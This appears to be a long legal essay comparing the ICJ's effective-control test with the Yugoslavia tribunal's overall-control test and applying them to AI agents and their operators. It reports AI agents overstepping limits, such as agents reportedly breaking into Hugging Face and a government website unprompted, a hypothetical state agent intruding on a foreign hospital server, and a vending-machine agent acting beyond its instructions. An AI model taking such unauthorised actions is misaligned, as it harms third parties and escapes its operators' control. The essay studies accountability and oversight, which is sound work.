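# Effective and Overall Control: Which Oversight Ties an Autonomous Agent's Acts to Its Operator

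## When does an agent's act count as its operator's?

In international law, attribution is the step by which a court treats the act of a person or group as the act of a state. States can act only through people, but people also act for themselves, so the law needs a way to tell which acts are the state's. Courts have disagreed most about armed groups that a foreign government backs. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, asks whether the state had effective control of the particular operation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals for crimes in the wars of the 1990s, required only overall control of the group. A similar difficulty now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little human direction. An agent's operator is the state, company or person that runs it and for whose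 purposes it acts. Some operators watch their agents closely, some can stop them, and some have done little more than approve their launch.

Suppose a ministry runs an agent to defend its own computer network, and the agent enters a hospital's server in another country without being asked to. This example doesn't yet specify how closely officials were watching, whether they could have cut the connection, or exactly what they had told the agent to do.

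Tsvetelina van Benthem describes nearly the same case in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In her hypothetical, a model that a state uses for its own defence mounts an operation against another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She discusses it alongside real incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools, and in late September the press reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. The first incident was between companies and the second between a company and a government, whereas the ministry's agent in a foreign hospital would set one state against another, so the law of state responsibility would apply.

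### Attribution, breach and liability

After the July break-in, eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) described the question of who is responsible as new in law. That question has three parts: whose act the intrusion was (attribution), whether that act broke a rule binding on whoever did it (breach), and who must pay for or otherwise remedy the harm (liability).

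The basic text for states is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers call the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the UN body that codifies international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only when the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawful conduct can also be attributable to the state, such as a polite letter from the ministry to the hospital.

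The break-in can be attributed to the state even if nobody at the ministry meant the agent to do it. The International Law Commission holds that only the state's act matters, whatever anyone intended, unless the rule at issue contains a mental element. Some rules do (genocide requires an intent to destroy a group), and in those cases the missing intention defeats the claim of breach. For the hospital, the likely rule is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, and van Benthem's post sets out to examine whether that duty has a mental element.

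Weapons law had the same puzzle before AI, and still has it. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an automated system guarding a military base that mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of that kind violates the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. She traces the disagreement to the duty itself rather than to anything peculiar to AI. Criminal law raises a different problem. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. A prosecutor might therefore find nobody to charge over the hospital's server, even if the state were still responsible for it.

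Attribution does not depend on proof of causation either. The International Law Commission bases it on criteria set by international law, not on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". An old arbitration concerned two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and had used means that came with it. It did not need to find that the government had caused the killing, and a countermanding order from their superiors would have made no difference. Causation is also not enough for attribution. Nothing a state-founded company does would have happened without the state, but founding the company does not by itself make its conduct the state's.

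Marques (2026), in *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, argues that responsibility for AI cyber operations should depend on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, because the intentions behind an opaque system may be impossible to reconstruct. A state that deployed such a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would then be responsible for harm resulting from the system's predictable behaviour. His example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly built to attack particular industrial control systems, which spread well beyond them. This is a persuasive account of breach, and it fits how several governments already judge cyber force by its consequences. It works less well for attribution, because states can foresee plenty of private wrongdoing that is not attributable to them. Marques himself relies on the ordinary rule about state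 organs for attribution.

A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent foreseeable private wrongdoing. If private people seize a foreign embassy, the government is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building. This duty to take reasonable steps against harm by others is called due diligence, and a state can breach it even when the others' acts are not attributable to it. If a court decided that the agent's intrusion was not the state's act, the ministry's failure to restrict the agent could still be a wrong in itself.

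Liability is the last question, and causation matters here because a state owes reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. A government may also owe compensation without having broken any rule, as when it lawfully takes private property for a public purpose. In national law the ministry may be a separate legal person with its own budget, and perhaps the only body the hospital can sue, but international law treats the state as one. The agent itself pays nothing because, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, current law treats AI as property without legal personhood.

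The remaining party is the developer, the company that built the model, when it is not also the operator. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, above all for developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt to divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. Under such a rule, a developer might have to pay for the hospital's losses even if no court treated the intrusion as the developer's act.

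### The routes to attribution

The Articles on State Responsibility contain a closed list. Unless a state has given some special undertaking, it does not answer for conduct that falls outside every one of the rules. Five of them could matter for an AI agent:

- Article 4 covers organs. Whatever an organ of the state does in that capacity is the state's act, whether the organ is a cabinet ministry or a village mayor, and a government cannot escape by denying the status of organ to a body that in truth acts as one.
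- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but hold public powers under national law, while they use those powers. If a railway company has its own police, the arrests count as acts of the state and the ticket sales do not.
- Article 7 covers excess of authority. Organs and empowered bodies commit the state even when they overstep their powers or disobey instructions, provided they are acting in their official capacity.
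- Article 8 covers private persons and groups who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. Any one of the three is enough, and it is over the word "control" that the two tests compete.
- Article 11 covers later adoption. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran, the Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that this turned it into an act of the state. Mere approval of what someone else has done is normally not enough.

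The remaining rules cover state organs lent to another state, people who carry out government functions when the authorities have collapsed, and rebels who win.

When nobody asked for the act, attribution depends heavily on whether Article 7 or Article 8 applies. Disobedience is no defence under Article 7, but it can be under Article 8, because in the International Law Commission's view a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. So if the agent counts as part of the ministry, its visit to the hospital is the state's act even if the minister did not expect it. If the agent counts as separate, the result depends on the state's instructions, direction or control.

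*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, both from October 2026, treat the ministry's case as easy. They argue that when a state's own organ fields a system, Article 4 settles attribution regardless of what carried out the individual action, and that Article 8 applies only when the state works through someone outside its organs. They may well be right, but it remains disputed whether the law can attribute software's conduct at all without some showing of control. Even on their view, control still matters if the ministry hires a private contractor with no public powers to run the agent, because the case then falls under Article 8.

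### What makes an agent autonomous

Agents are autonomous here in the fairly modest sense that they choose the steps towards a goal their operator picks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as systems that act over time towards complex goals, use outside tools, and work under limited or intermittent human oversight. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents deployed by states, adds that a user can instruct them in ordinary language and then leave them to work without detailed further instruction.

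An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount shows how far an agent's acts can depart from its operator's instructions. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks competently enough, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Nobody had chosen any of those steps. The hospital intrusion has the same structure, but the stakes are higher.

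Military lawyers use "autonomous" a little differently. In the definitions Pacholska collects, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The systems in service when she wrote chose only from categories of target that humans had defined beforehand. She reserves "fully autonomous" for a hypothetical weapon that could change its own operating rules beyond any framework set in advance, and whose attack nobody could call off. The ministry's agent fits neither description well, because it has no fixed library of permitted steps but someone may be able to stop it.

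### Four kinds of oversight

An agent may take several consequential actions before a human intervenes. The kind of oversight an operator has determines what it can do before, during and after those actions.

| Kind of oversight | What the operator does | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observes the agent's actions, outputs or reasoning | While the agent runs, or afterwards from its logs | Nothing by itself |
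| Override | Blocks, corrects or halts the agent | While the agent is acting | The step under way and those that would follow |
| Reward specification | Fixes what the agent is trained or told to pursue, through rewards, written principles or task instructions | In training, or when it receives its task | Its aims and general tendencies, but no single step directly |
| Deployment approval | Decides to let the agent operate, usually after testing | Before the agent acts | Whether it runs at all, and on what terms |

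At the ministry, monitoring is an analyst reading the log as the agent connects to the hospital, and override is the command that cuts the connection. Deployment approval is the signature that allowed the agent onto the network. Reward specification is harder to attribute, because the operator and the developer usually share it. The ministry writes the task, such as "find out where the attacks come from", but the developer's earlier training shaped how persistently the model pursues its tasks and how readily it intrudes on other people's systems. An operator can also have one kind of oversight without the others. The analyst may have no authority to cut the connection, and the official who does may be asleep when the agent connects.

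Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge and correct a more capable AI system, for example by having a second model look for faults in the first one's work. It matters here because an analyst who can read the agent's log and switch the agent off, but cannot understand what it is doing, has no good way of knowing when to intervene.

### States and companies

Both control tests concern the responsibility of states, and the International Law Commission's Articles cover only states. If a company ran the same agent to guard its own network, the hospital would bring any claim against the company under national law, and no court would have to decide whether the company had effective control in the ICJ's sense. Anyone applying either test to a company is arguing by analogy. The company's home state would not be responsible for the intrusion merely because the company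 was registered there.

The analogy has some merit, since private law also has attribution problems. A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission deals with attributing the actions of automated systems to the people who use them, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a principal's liability for an AI agent's torts depends on how much control the principal exercises. But international law limits attribution for a reason that is partly specific to states. The aim is to hold a state responsible for what it does as an organisation, while leaving the millions of people and firms under its jurisdiction room to act on their own account. A court may need to separate a company's conduct from the private conduct of its employees and contractors, but a company has no population, so the case for a demanding test is weaker when the operator is a company.

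## What does effective control require?

The effective control test, the stricter of the two, comes from a lawsuit Nicaragua brought against the United States. After the Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in 1979, the United States began to back an armed opposition, the contras. Nicaragua sued over that support and over attacks on its ports and oil depots. The International Court of Justice (1986) held that most of the port and depot attacks were acts of the United States, but that the contras' alleged abuses were not. The easiest way to see what the test requires is to compare the people who carried out the two sets of acts.

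### The operatives whose raids counted

The CIA called one group of its operatives "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", or UCLAs. According to Nicaragua, they came from unidentified Latin American countries and worked for pay on the direct instructions of United States military or intelligence personnel. In early 1984 mines exploded in and around three Nicaraguan ports. The Court found that the President had authorised a government agency to lay mines there, and that people paid by the agency had laid them on its instructions and under American supervision.

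Nicaragua also listed ten attacks and similar incidents, and the International Court of Justice saw a common pattern in seven of them. The CIA provided a mother ship, the United States government provided speedboats, guns and ammunition, and the UCLAs carried out the attacks. Their raid on the port of Corinto in October 1983 destroyed five oil tanks and forced many residents to leave. Nobody proved that American soldiers had taken a direct part, but United States personnel had joined in the "planning, direction, support and execution" of the operations, and that was enough to make the attacks acts of the United States. At the time, the raids were attributed to the contras. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said that the CIA told the FDN to claim responsibility for some of them.

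The Court dropped the other two incidents. In one, a light aircraft attacked Managua's airport, and the press reported that the ARDE had bought the plane from the CIA. There was no evidence that the CIA had planned the attack or that its people had taken part, so the reported sale made no difference.

### Why the contras' acts did not count

Nicaragua accused the contras of murder, torture and kidnapping, and argued that the United States was responsible for these acts because the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy. The International Court of Justice accepted much of the factual basis for this argument. The contra force grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983 as American money arrived, and the Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN. The Court did not find that the United States had created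 the contras, because small bands of former National Guardsmen were already raiding across the border before American support began.

The Court then named seven forms of support that would not be enough in themselves, even if American participation in them was "preponderant or decisive".

| Form of support | What the Court had before it |
|---|---|
| Financing | Money for military activities from 1981 to the end of September 1984, with a ceiling of $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year |
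| Organising | Chamorro's account of how the CIA arranged the mergers that produced the FDN |
| Training | American trainers and advisers, who stayed outside Nicaragua |
| Supplying | Intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, and supply aircraft |
| Equipping | Weapons, radar coverage and sophisticated communications |
| Selecting targets | A shift in 1983 towards power plants and storage depots, which Nicaragua traced to the highest level of the United States government |
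| Planning the whole operation | A number of operations that American advisers had planned, or had at least worked on closely with the contras |

Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary ..." in which the abuses took place. General control over a heavily dependent force would not be enough, the Court reasoned, because members of the contras could well have committed such acts without American control.

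Effective control required quite specific proof. Nicaragua pointed out that every contra offensive had followed a new infusion of American funds. The International Court of Justice accepted that an offensive might have to wait for the money, but said this did not show that the United States had paid each instalment to set off a particular offensive, or had planned that offensive. Chamorro's evidence described something close to command. He said the CIA directed the FDN not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then directed it to destroy them in 1984. The Court was still not satisfied that the United States had devised the strategy and tactics behind all the contras' operations.

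Planning had counted for much with the UCLAs because the Americans had helped to plan and direct the raids themselves, and those raids were the wrongs that Nicaragua complained of. It was insufficient with the contras because the alleged wrongs were murders and kidnappings in the course of a long campaign. An adviser could pick a bridge for the contras to blow up without deciding that they should shoot a prisoner on the way home.

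The Court called the support in the list of seven insufficient "in itself" and on the evidence it had. That wording seems to allow that proof of planning and target selection for one operation could be enough to show control of that operation.

The United States was still responsible for its own dealings with the contras, including its supply of a CIA manual on guerrilla warfare. But since the contras' acts were not American acts, the Court did not have to decide whether the contras had committed the abuses.

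### Complete dependence

Before turning to effective control, the International Court of Justice considered a broader claim, that the law should treat the whole contra force as an organ of the United States. This would have required the contras to be completely dependent on the United States. The Court looked at who had selected, installed and paid the contras' political leaders, who organised, trained and equipped the force, and who planned its operations, chose its targets and supported it in the field. From these factors it inferred that the contras were partially dependent, but it could not establish the exact extent.

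One difficulty for Nicaragua was that the contras kept fighting after October 1984, when American military aid was no longer authorised, though intelligence sharing and humanitarian aid could continue. The other was that dependence only gives a state the potential for control. In 1983 a congressional committee had described the contras as an independent force that the United States could control only by ending aid. The Court thought that this, paradoxically, underlined how much potential for control there was. It even accepted that the contras had been completely dependent in the early years. But it found no clear evidence that the United States had "actually exercised" enough control "in all fields" to justify treating the contras as acting on its behalf. The name "complete dependence" is therefore slightly misleading, because the claimant must also show that the state used the power that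 dependence gave it.

The International Court of Justice (2007) returned to the subject in a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had begun in 1993, with Serbia as the respondent. The case came to include the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. The Court explained that a group is completely dependent on a state when it is "merely the instrument" of that state and lacks real autonomy. Without such a rule, a state could escape responsibility by acting through groups whose independence was a fiction. But the Court also said that a group must be treated as a state organ in this way only in exceptional cases.

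The Bosnian Serbs showed how little independence is enough to defeat the claim. Belgrade paid the salaries of some of their officers, and their army could not have carried out its most important operations without Yugoslav support. Yet there had been differences over strategy between the two leaderships. For the Court these were evidence of "some qualified, but real, margin of independence", and the claim of complete dependence failed. (Whether software that runs on its operator's own computers has any such margin is a separate puzzle.)

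Complete dependence is harder to prove than effective control, but it makes the state responsible for much more. Once a group is completely dependent on a state, everything it does in its capacity as the state's instrument is the state's act, and a claimant need not prove that the state ordered each killing. Effective control has to be proved for each operation. A state that controlled one raid is responsible for that raid, but a claimant must prove control again to attribute the next one to it. A finding of effective control also does not make the fighters an organ of the state.

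The International Court of Justice explained this narrower reach by reasoning that, when fighters are not completely dependent on a state, the state is responsible because its own organs gave the instructions or exercised the control that led to the wrong. This differs slightly from Article 8, which treats the fighters' conduct itself as an act of the state. Under either description, a claimant in practice still has to identify officials who ordered or controlled what happened.

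### One operation at a time

Whether a state had effective control therefore depends a good deal on what a court counts as "the operation." In the Srebrenica case, a Dutch report concluded that Belgrade had known of the intended attack on the town, and a CIA study reported indications that Yugoslav army or security units might have contributed to the battle. Neither found evidence that Belgrade's forces had taken part in the executions that followed. The International Court of Justice looked for instructions or control over the massacres themselves, found neither, and held that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia. All the indications were that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had made the decision to kill.

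Bosnia had argued that because genocide consists of many acts at different times and places, the Court should assess control over the whole body of operations. The Court refused because the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise. It still found that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention, which required Serbia to try to prevent the massacres, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing.

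Proof is a serious obstacle under this test, because the best evidence of control is usually in the files of the state that denies it. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* argued that the majority should have required Serbia to produce unedited documents of its Supreme Defence Council, or else have drawn inferences more freely. That is a fair complaint about the Srebrenica case, and it would apply to almost any covert operation. In 1986 the Court had drawn an inference from silence, taking President Reagan's decision not to comment on possible CIA links to the Corinto raid as an admission that the United States had "something to do with" the attack, but not that its personnel were necessarily involved.

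### Instructions, direction or control

The International Law Commission explains in its commentary on Article 8 that conduct under a state's direction or control is attributable to the state only if the state directed or controlled "the specific operation" and the conduct was an integral part of it. Conduct that was only incidental or peripheral to the operation and escaped the state's control is not attributable on this basis. Suppose the adviser had controlled the raid on the bridge from start to finish. If the fighters shot the prisoner to keep the raid secret, the killing looks like part of the operation and would probably be attributable, even if the adviser had told them to take no lives. If one of them later took revenge on a personal enemy in a nearby village, that act probably would not be attributable.

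The Commission's summary of the Nicaragua case is not quite accurate. The Commission writes that the contras' own acts were attributable to the United States "in certain individual instances", but the raids that the Court attributed to the United States were carried out by the UCLAs, who Nicaragua argued were not contras. The error matters because it suggests that the Court found effective control over some contra operations, which would give later courts an example to follow. The Court actually found that the UCLAs worked under American direction and that nobody had proved American control over the contras' operations.

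The instructions, direction or control that a claimant relies on under Article 8 must relate to the wrongful conduct. Instructions typically cover people whom a state recruits to supplement its own forces, such as "volunteers" it sends to a neighbouring country. This applies even if they are private individuals and their task is not governmental. The Commission says much less about how direction differs from control, and mostly treats the two as a pair. Mačák, who writes about cyber operations, argues that Article 8 contains three independent standards.

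On one workable reading, a state gives instructions when it sets a task in advance, directs when it guides people as they carry the task out, and controls when it has power over the course of the operation, with or without orders. On any reading, the word "effective" applies only to control. The International Court of Justice worded the test this way in 2007, requiring either the state's instructions or directions, or its effective control. Someone who can prove that officials ordered the wrongful act therefore does not need to prove effective control as well. The UCLAs fit most naturally under instructions or direction, though the Court decided their case fifteen years before the Commission finished Article 8 and did not name a rule.

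Other tribunals have been similarly demanding. In *The Standard of State Control in Attributing the Conduct of Non-State Actors*, Rezaei and Fazaeli (2025) found that the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up after the Iranian revolution, requires effective control and also a causal link between that control and the violation.

The same approach appears in cases about state-owned companies, which are probably closer to an AI operator's position than cases about guerrillas. In one claim the Commission cites, a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributed to the state because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state when there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. Ownership alone is rather like the general control the United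 States might have had over the contras.

### Other tests with the same name

Lawyers also use "effective control" for three tests that have little to do with Article 8, and a case about one of them is a poor guide to the others:

- For occupied territory, it means a foreign army's hold over an area, which brings duties towards the people there without proof that the army controlled any particular operation.
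- For commanders, it means the practical ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, and a commander who has that ability and fails to use it can be personally guilty.
- For peacekeepers, it decides whether the troops' conduct belongs to the United Nations or to the country that sent them.

### Three questions to ask of an agent

The test for armed groups comes down to three questions that can be asked about any AI agent, including the ministry's agent that entered a foreign hospital's server.

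Officials ordered the defence of the ministry's network, but nobody ordered the entry into the hospital. The Srebrenica judgment suggests that a court would consider the entry separately from the defence, just as the court in that case considered the massacres separately from the assault on the town. The ministry could not rely on that too heavily, however, because the entry may be an integral part of the defence if tracing attackers regularly means going into other people's machines.

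Effective control depends on who decided to target the hospital. It would be enough if an official picked the hospital or told the agent to enter whatever server the attack had come through. If the agent picked the hospital by itself, it would not be enough that the ministry had paid for the agent, equipped it and given it a general mission. The United States had done as much for the contras, and the International Court of Justice still did not find effective control.

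To judge effective control, one would want to know which officials could redirect the agent once it had reached the hospital, and what they did in those minutes. The agent's logs may well contain the answer, but the ministry would hold them.

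## What does overall control require, and why is it disputed?

A state has overall control of an armed group when it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan the group's general activity. A claimant does not have to prove that the state ordered or directed the particular act. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 2007, at least for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's acts.

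### Why a criminal court needed a test of control

Tadić headed the local board of the Serb Democratic Party in Kozarac, a Bosnian town that Serb forces attacked on 24 May 1992, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. The attack killed about 800 civilians, and the Serb forces held other non-Serbs in prison camps where detainees were beaten, tortured and executed. The tribunal's trial judges convicted Tadić of war crimes and crimes against humanity but acquitted him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties on the treatment of people in wartime.

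The rules on grave breaches apply only in an international armed conflict. Until 19 May 1992 the conflict clearly was international, because the Yugoslav army was fighting in Bosnia. On that day the army formally withdrew, leaving behind a Bosnian Serb army made up largely of its former soldiers. The attack on Kozarac came five days later. If the Bosnian Serbs were by then fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which now consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, the war was still international; otherwise it had become internal and the acquittal was right.

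The appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999) therefore had to decide when a group outside a state's army acts for that state. Nobody was suing Yugoslavia, and the tribunal had no power to try a state.

### From the Geneva Conventions to state responsibility

The ICTY judges began with the Third Geneva Convention, which deals with prisoners of war. Under it, a militia outside the regular armed forces can qualify as a lawful combatant force only if it "belongs" to a party to the conflict. The judges reasoned that a militia belongs to a state only if the state has some control over it, because after the Second World War governments had agreed to be held accountable for the irregular forces they sponsored. But neither the Conventions nor the rest of the law of war specified how much control the state needed, so the judges turned to the law of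 state responsibility.

The prosecution objected that Tadić's guilt and Yugoslavia's responsibility were separate matters, and wanted the judges to require only a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia. The defence conceded that the facts would satisfy such a test. The judges replied that both matters depended first on whether people without official status had acted for a state. If they had, one court might hold the state responsible and another might treat the war as international, but the judges thought the conditions for acting on a state's behalf logically had to be the same in both. Much of the later dispute is about this reasoning.

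On state responsibility, the judges thought the Nicaragua judgment's requirement of effective control conflicted with the logic of attribution. The rules of attribution exist partly to stop a government from using private people for work that its officials cannot or should not do, then disowning them when they break the law. The judges inferred that a state must have control over the people concerned, but that the degree of control could vary with the circumstances, and they saw no reason to require a high degree every time.

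The premise about evasion is sound, and the International Court of Justice also relies on it when it treats a completely dependent group as a state organ. The premise doesn't settle where the threshold should be, though. A state that uses a militia as a front is clearly evading responsibility, but it is less clear that a state is doing so when it arms and advises a militia that has its own aims.

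### The tribunal's three standards

The ICTY ended up with three standards, and which one applies depends on who carried out the act.

| Who acted | What makes the act the state's | An example the tribunal gave |
|---|---|---|
| An organised, hierarchical group | Overall control of the group | The Bosnian Serb army |
| A single person or an unorganised group | Specific instructions for the act, or public approval of it afterwards | The militants who seized the United States embassy in Tehran |
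| A private person who behaves as part of the state's own machinery | The person's actual conduct within the state's structure, whatever the instructions | Inmates whom the staff of Nazi camps put in authority over other inmates |

The standard based on actual conduct came from Second World War cases. Menten, a Dutchman, for example, was never formally a member of the German forces, but he wore a German police uniform, interpreted for a special unit and was present when it killed civilians in Poland. The Dutch courts treated him as a functionary of the enemy.

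Overall control requires the state to have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. The state need not plan every operation, choose the targets or give orders about particular acts. Money, weapons and training alone are not enough, and the ICTY pointed out that states attacked by national liberation movements had not generally blamed the governments that gave those movements bases or supplies.

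The two courts differ most sharply over planning. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that planning and the selection of targets did not, in themselves, make the contras' abuses American acts. For the ICTY, help with general planning turns support into control. Under that standard, the contras' abuses might well have been attributable to the United States, although the ICTY said it would require more extensive and compelling evidence when the fighting is outside the controlling state's territory. It thought control could be easier to establish against a neighbouring state that was using the group to enlarge its own territory.

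The tribunal kept this test in later cases. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a collection of rulings kept by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, includes a 2000 appeal judgment in which the judges said that courts should weigh all the elements of control together. They accepted that the standard was less rigorous than effective control and defended it as a way to protect more civilians. In 2001 the appeals judges added that a state could have overall control even of forces that chose their own means and tactics, as long as those forces took part in a common strategy with the state.

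For individuals, the ICTY's standard is close to the one in the Nicaragua case, with one exception that has received less attention. The judges imagined a government that hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, whom the detective then mistreats without being instructed to. They thought the state would be responsible because it had specifically asked him to carry out a task on its behalf. They cited no precedent for this and relied on an analogy with officials who exceed their powers. The example conflicts with the International Law Commission's general view of cases in which outsiders carry out lawful instructions unlawfully.

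### Why orders for each act become unnecessary

A militia normally has a chain of command and rules that its members follow. A state that controls the leadership can therefore influence what a great many fighters do without giving orders to any of them. A state with general authority over a lone individual has no such structure to work through, so its authority explains much less about why he did a particular thing. (Whether a system of many AI agents has enough structure to count as a group is a question of its own.)

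The judges also compared controlled groups with a state's own soldiers. In the Youmans case, a 1926 arbitration, a Mexican official had ordered soldiers to protect some Americans from a mob, but the soldiers joined in killing them. The arbitrators still held Mexico responsible, because soldiers who loot or kill are almost always disobeying some order, and a government that could use their disobedience as a defence would hardly ever be responsible. The ICTY applied the same reasoning to an organised group under a state's overall control, so the state is responsible for the group's activities whether or not it requested each one.

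Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, gave a further reason for treating individuals differently. A private person who injures another state may try to shift the blame by claiming to have worked for a government, and a demanding test protects the government from that claim. He argued that if a state systematically supports an organised group and helps coordinate its operations, one can assume that the group acts under the state's authority. Cassese was defending his own work, since he had been a judge in the Tadić appeal.

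However, the argument from hierarchy doesn't show that a militia's commanders obey a foreign government. A chain of command only makes it likely that fighters obey their commanders. A disciplined militia may even find it easier to defy its sponsor than a disorganised one would. The Youmans case doesn't resolve this problem, because the soldiers there already belonged to Mexico's army. Requiring the sponsor to have a role in planning partly addresses it, but that role could be quite small.

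The Tadić case was an easy test of the argument. After the withdrawal in May 1992, the Bosnian Serb army kept largely the same commanders, troops, weapons and suppliers, and Belgrade kept paying its officers. The trial judges had seen this as cooperation between allies, because there was no evidence of orders from Belgrade that overrode the local commanders. The appeals judges answered that two forces with the same objectives would hardly ever need such orders, and that Belgrade had deliberately disguised its role. They found that the two were in effect still one army under the general staff in Belgrade. On findings that strong, the Bosnian Serbs of 1992 might have met even the test of complete dependence. The appeals judges convicted Tadić of grave breaches, but after further appeals his sentence was twenty years, the same as he had first received.

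### Do the precedents support overall control?

The ICTY treated practice as the decisive reason to depart from the Nicaragua test. It found that courts had required specific instructions for individuals but not for members of military or paramilitary groups. Milanović wrote in *State Responsibility for Genocide* (2006), which Cassese quotes, that the tribunal was "simply wrong" about the law of state responsibility and that the cases it relied on, including four main ones, did not support overall control.

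In the Stephens case, a member of an irregular auxiliary force killed an American during a civil war in Mexico. The arbitrators held Mexico responsible without asking whether anyone had ordered the killing. The case shows that a court can hold a state responsible without finding specific orders. But the man was serving as an auxiliary to Mexico's own army, which is quite different from a foreign state backing rebels across a border.

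The Yeager case concerned Iranian revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home in February 1979, held them in a hotel for three days and took their money at the airport. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible. Milanović objected that the guards were doing the work of a government, and that a state which lets private people exercise public powers is responsible for them without any test of control. Cassese replied that the claims tribunal had in substance found control and had not required specific instructions. The decision only weakly supports either reading, because the claims tribunal presumed that the guards were acting for the new government "or at least" exercising governmental authority in the absence of officials. Moreover, Rezaei and Fazaeli concluded in 2025 that the claims tribunal requires effective control.

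In Loizidou, a woman could not reach her property in northern Cyprus. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the policies of the local authorities because Turkish troops had "effective overall control" of that part of the island. The wording is close to the tribunal's, but the control was over territory. Milanović argued that the case concerned jurisdiction, meaning whether the applicant came under Turkey's obligations at all, and had nothing to do with attribution. Cassese thought the court had to settle attribution to settle jurisdiction, though he conceded that the Tadić judgment had perhaps not been clear enough about the role of territory. The European Court later supported Milanović's reading, saying in Catan v. Moldova and Russia (2012) that it had never equated its test of jurisdiction with the test for a state's responsibility.

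A German court in Düsseldorf found in 1997 that the Bosnian Serbs were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf, given their close links to it in personnel, organisation and supplies. It did not look for orders from Belgrade. But like the tribunal, it was trying an individual and had to decide whether the war was international.

Four cases of this kind are weak support for a general rule about foreign states and armed groups. They are still evidence that effective control is not the only possible test, which is all the ICTY needed to show to depart from it.

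### The reply from The Hague

Bosnia relied on this argument in the case about the Srebrenica genocide. The International Court of Justice answered it in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), usually known as the Bosnian Genocide judgment.

The Court first noted that the tribunal tried individuals and did not need to rule on the responsibility of states. It therefore gave great weight to the tribunal's findings about events and the guilt of the accused, but not to its views on general international law. Judge Shahabuddeen, a member of the tribunal, had already made a similar point. He thought that the appeal only required deciding whether Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb army, and that this was a different question from whether Yugoslavia was responsible for that army's crimes.

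Cassese made a good case that the tribunal had the power to rule on attribution. International courts regularly decide points from neighbouring fields when a case requires it, as the International Court of Justice did when it applied criminal law in the genocide case. But a court can have the power to decide a point without binding anyone else, and Shahabuddeen's approach suggests that the tribunal could have classified the war without a general theory of attribution.

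The International Court of Justice next argued that the two questions do not logically require the same test. The involvement that makes a war international may differ from the involvement that makes a state responsible for a specific act. This seems right, because the two questions serve different purposes. Classifying a war as international gives the people caught up in it fuller legal protection, which is a reason to set the threshold fairly low. Attribution determines who committed a particular wrong. The tribunal defended its less rigorous standard by pointing to the protection of civilians. That is a good reason to use overall control to classify wars, but a weaker reason to use it to decide who committed a massacre. The Court allowed that the test might well be suitable for classification, but took no position on it.

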